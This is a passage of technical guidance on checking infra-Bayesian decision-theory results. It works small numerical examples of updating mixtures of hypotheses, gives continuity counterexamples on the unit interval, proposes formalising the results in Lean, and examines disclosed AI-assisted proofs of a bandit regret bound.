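H(x, y) = min( 0.30x + 0.70y + 0.35, 0.45x + 0.55y + 0.275 )

The extra point now carries the probabilities of tails. If some masses are above 1, as they are after rescaling, we can first divide the functional by the largest mass. A suitable representation theorem for risk measures therefore gives LF-duality for these functionals, so a reader doesn't need Appel's unposted pages for that part.

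The literature on robust Markov decision processes may help check results about sequences of decisions. In these processes, each action has a set of possible transition probabilities, and an adversary picks from the set. Appel and Kosoy note that this is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game. But they warn that most learning results for these processes assume that the sets have a particular shape and that the training data comes from simulating the probabilities at their centres. Learning theorems therefore often won't carry over directly, though planning theorems may.

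Some theorems have a classical counterpart that is too weak to replace them. For example, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem corresponds to *Proofs Theorem 1* for ordinary probabilities, but it doesn't show that the limit exists when Murphy can choose again at every step.

### Test it on a small space

A space with two or three points is enough to test formulas. The natural numbers are a good test for hidden assumptions about compactness, and the interval from 0 to 1 for assumptions about continuity.

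The theorem about updating is a good first result to check. If an agent has a prior over several infra-Bayesian hypotheses, it can either update their mixture directly or update each hypothesis and then mix the results with new weights. The theorem gives the weights that make both methods agree.

Take two hypotheses with weight 1/2 each. A lamp can be red, green or off, and each hypothesis contains two distributions:

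| | Red | Green | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A, first distribution | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis A, second distribution | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hypothesis B, first distribution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hypothesis B, second distribution | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The agent learns that the lamp is on. The lowest probability of this is 0.4 under A and 0.1 under B. If the agent would have received nothing had the lamp been off, the new weights should be proportional to these numbers, which makes them 0.8 and 0.2.

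To test this, consider a bet that pays 1 if the lamp is red. Its worst-case value before the update is 0.1 under both hypotheses. Dividing by the lowest probability that the lamp is on, which is 0.4 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, gives updated values of 0.25 and 1. With the new weights, the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, whereas the old weights would give 0.625. Updating the mixture directly also gives 0.4, since the bet's average worst-case value is 0.1, the average lowest probability that the lamp is on is 0.25, and 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4.

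Lower probabilities are the right weights only when the ruled-out branch pays nothing. In general, the weight depends on the gap between two worst cases, one in which the remaining branch pays 1 and one in which it pays 0. The ruled-out branch pays its original amount in both. Suppose the agent would have received 1 with the lamp off:

| Payoff with the lamp off | Gap under A | Gap under B | New weight of A | New weight of B |
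|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With a payoff of 1, the gaps are the highest probabilities that the lamp is on. The updated value of the bet is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5 under A and (0.7 − 0.1)/0.9 = 2/3 under B. Mixing these with weights 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6, which matches the direct update, (0.7 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.6. The theorem holds again here, but the same observation now favours B. Someone who uses only lower probabilities in the theorem could therefore update in the wrong direction.

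The example also points to a general proof of the formula. The mixture's numerator and denominator are weighted sums of the hypotheses' numerators and denominators, and the new weights make the denominators cancel. A hypothesis with a gap of 0 drops out, even if one of its distributions made the observation likely. The proof must also show that each updated set is still an infradistribution, which requires the arguments about closed sets in Section 1.2.

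Testing a condition on the interval from 0 to 1 can settle what it means. Antiscott-continuity concerns pointwise limits, but its name could suggest the kind of limit used in domain theory, which here would be the largest continuous function that lies below every function in the sequence.

For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let

f_k(x) = max(0, 1 − kx)

Each function f_k is a spike with height 1 at x = 0 that reaches 0 at x = 1/k. Any continuous function below all of them is at most 0 at every x above 0, so by continuity it is at most 0 at x = 0 too. On the domain-theory reading, the functions therefore decrease to the zero function. But a unit mass at 0 assigns 1 to every f_k and 0 to the zero function, so it would fail the condition even though it is an ordinary probability distribution.

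The problem doesn't arise if the limit is taken separately at each point. That limit is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere. It isn't continuous, so it isn't a payoff function and the condition doesn't apply to the sequence.

With these spikes, the uniform distribution passes on either reading, because it gives f_k the value 1/(2k), which tends to 0. Making it fail requires a more complicated sequence. Some closed subsets of the interval contain no smaller interval but still have a total length of 1/2. Let K be one of them, and replace kx in the formula with k times the distance from x to K. The new functions also have the zero function as their largest continuous lower bound, but their uniform averages never fall below 1/2. A similar construction works for every probability distribution on the interval, so the domain-theory reading would exclude all of these distributions.

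The functions 1 − f_k provide a corresponding test for Scott-continuity. Their smallest continuous upper bound is the constant 1, but each has integral 0 under a unit mass at 0.

### Have a program check it

No infra-Bayesian theorem seems to have a public machine-checked proof, in Lean or another proof assistant. Someone writing one could start from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which includes Dini's theorem, the weak topology on finite nonnegative measures, and the separation theorems behind LF-duality. A-measures would therefore be easier to formalise than sa-measures, which also need a topology on signed measures.

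Lean would catch a gap in the proof of Lemma 38 in Kosoy's bandits paper. The written proof cancels a group's old total, and Lean accepts that step only with a proof that the total isn't 0. No such proof exists for an empty group, so the person formalising the lemma would have to treat empty groups separately. Lean also treats any number divided by 0 as 0, so in the example with three points, the proof's formula gives masses of 0, 0 and 0.7. These add up to 0.7 instead of 1, so they don't form a probability distribution.

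The missing case also explains why the lemma assumes that every group contains at least one point. The written proof never visibly uses this assumption, but the missing case requires it, because when a group with no mass gains some, the new mass must be placed on a point in that group.

A formalisation can still contain a mistaken definition. For example, if someone formalised Antiscott-continuity with the largest continuous lower bound, Lean would accept correct proofs about that condition, even though no probability distribution on the interval satisfies it. The best protection is to formalise some small cases alongside the definitions. For the 2022 definition of an inframeasure, one could prove that every unit mass qualifies, that inf (f(n) + n) qualifies, and that lim inf f(n) doesn't. A wrong definition would probably fail at least one of these tests.

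Finite sets are the most promising place to start. One could formalise LF-duality there, then Lemma 1 of infra-Bayesian physicalism, then Proposition 2.10. The Isomorphism Theorem would be a much larger project. *Proofs Theorem 1* is difficult for a different reason. Lean can't check "the same proof works" as a step, so someone would have to rewrite each argument borrowed from LBIT in full to cover the new objects.

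AI systems could do part of this work, and already contribute to the informal proofs. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they proved most of a T^(2/3) bound on regret themselves. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then used their notes to improve the bound to √T, ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, that reduces the main term from 10,000 to 1,000. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs from the authors' notes, and the authors revised the drafts several times. The disclosure doesn't mention a proof assistant, so readers have to check these proofs in the usual way.

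Some steps are easy to check. The argument for the better bound uses a score p, which is large when an arm's outcomes don't fit what the algorithm has learned so far. A central step is the inequality

λp + c²/(4λ) ≥ c√p

for positive λ. The left side minus the right side is the square of √(λp) − c/(2√λ), so it is never negative. Lean can verify an inequality like this with little help.

The constant c is the hard part. Kosoy and Pathak need a single c that works, with high probability, for every arm, outcome and state of the algorithm's knowledge at once, and they prove this in an appendix. A careful reader's time is best spent on that proof, because a formal version would have to cover random noise, changing matrices and an adversary that reacts to the past.

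Other parts of the appendix have short independent proofs. The T^(2/3) algorithm plays in blocks of n rounds and stores what it has learned in a matrix V. Kosoy and Pathak claim that it updates V only about log n times. Each update more than doubles V's determinant, because it adds a vector that lies outside the region V describes. But the vectors have squared length at most 3, which limits how fast the determinant can grow. If V has q rows, k updates are possible only when

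2^k ≤ (1 + 3kn/q)^q

This proves the claim for any fixed q. The theorem is correct about long-run growth, but this argument guarantees little at a million rounds. With three rows and blocks of 10,000 rounds, the inequality allows up to 57 updates. A million rounds contain only 100 such blocks, and the proof gives no useful guarantee for a block that ends in an update.

An AI system could also draft a formal proof in Lean, which would check every step regardless of the author. For the older posts, a person would first have to decide which version of "infradistribution" the theorem is about.
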